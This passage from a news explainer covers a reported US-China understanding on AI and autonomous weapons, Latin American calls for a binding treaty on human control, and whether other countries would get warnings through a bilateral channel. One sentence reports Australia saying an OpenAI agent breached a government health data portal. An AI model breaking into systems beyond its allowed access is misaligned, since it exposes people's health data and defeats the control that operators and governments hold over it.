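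Some smaller countries have also asked for stricter rules than the two powers have discussed. In 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty to keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. Bessent described a similar aim after Shenzhen, but he was reporting a private understanding between two leaders, which other countries cannot read or enforce.

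Other countries would not necessarily receive warnings sent through a channel between the United States and China. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Under the September agreement, the United States would have had no duty to tell Australia. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thinks other countries may follow the American and Chinese example. They could ask for warnings of their own without waiting for the two powers to agree on anything more ambitious.
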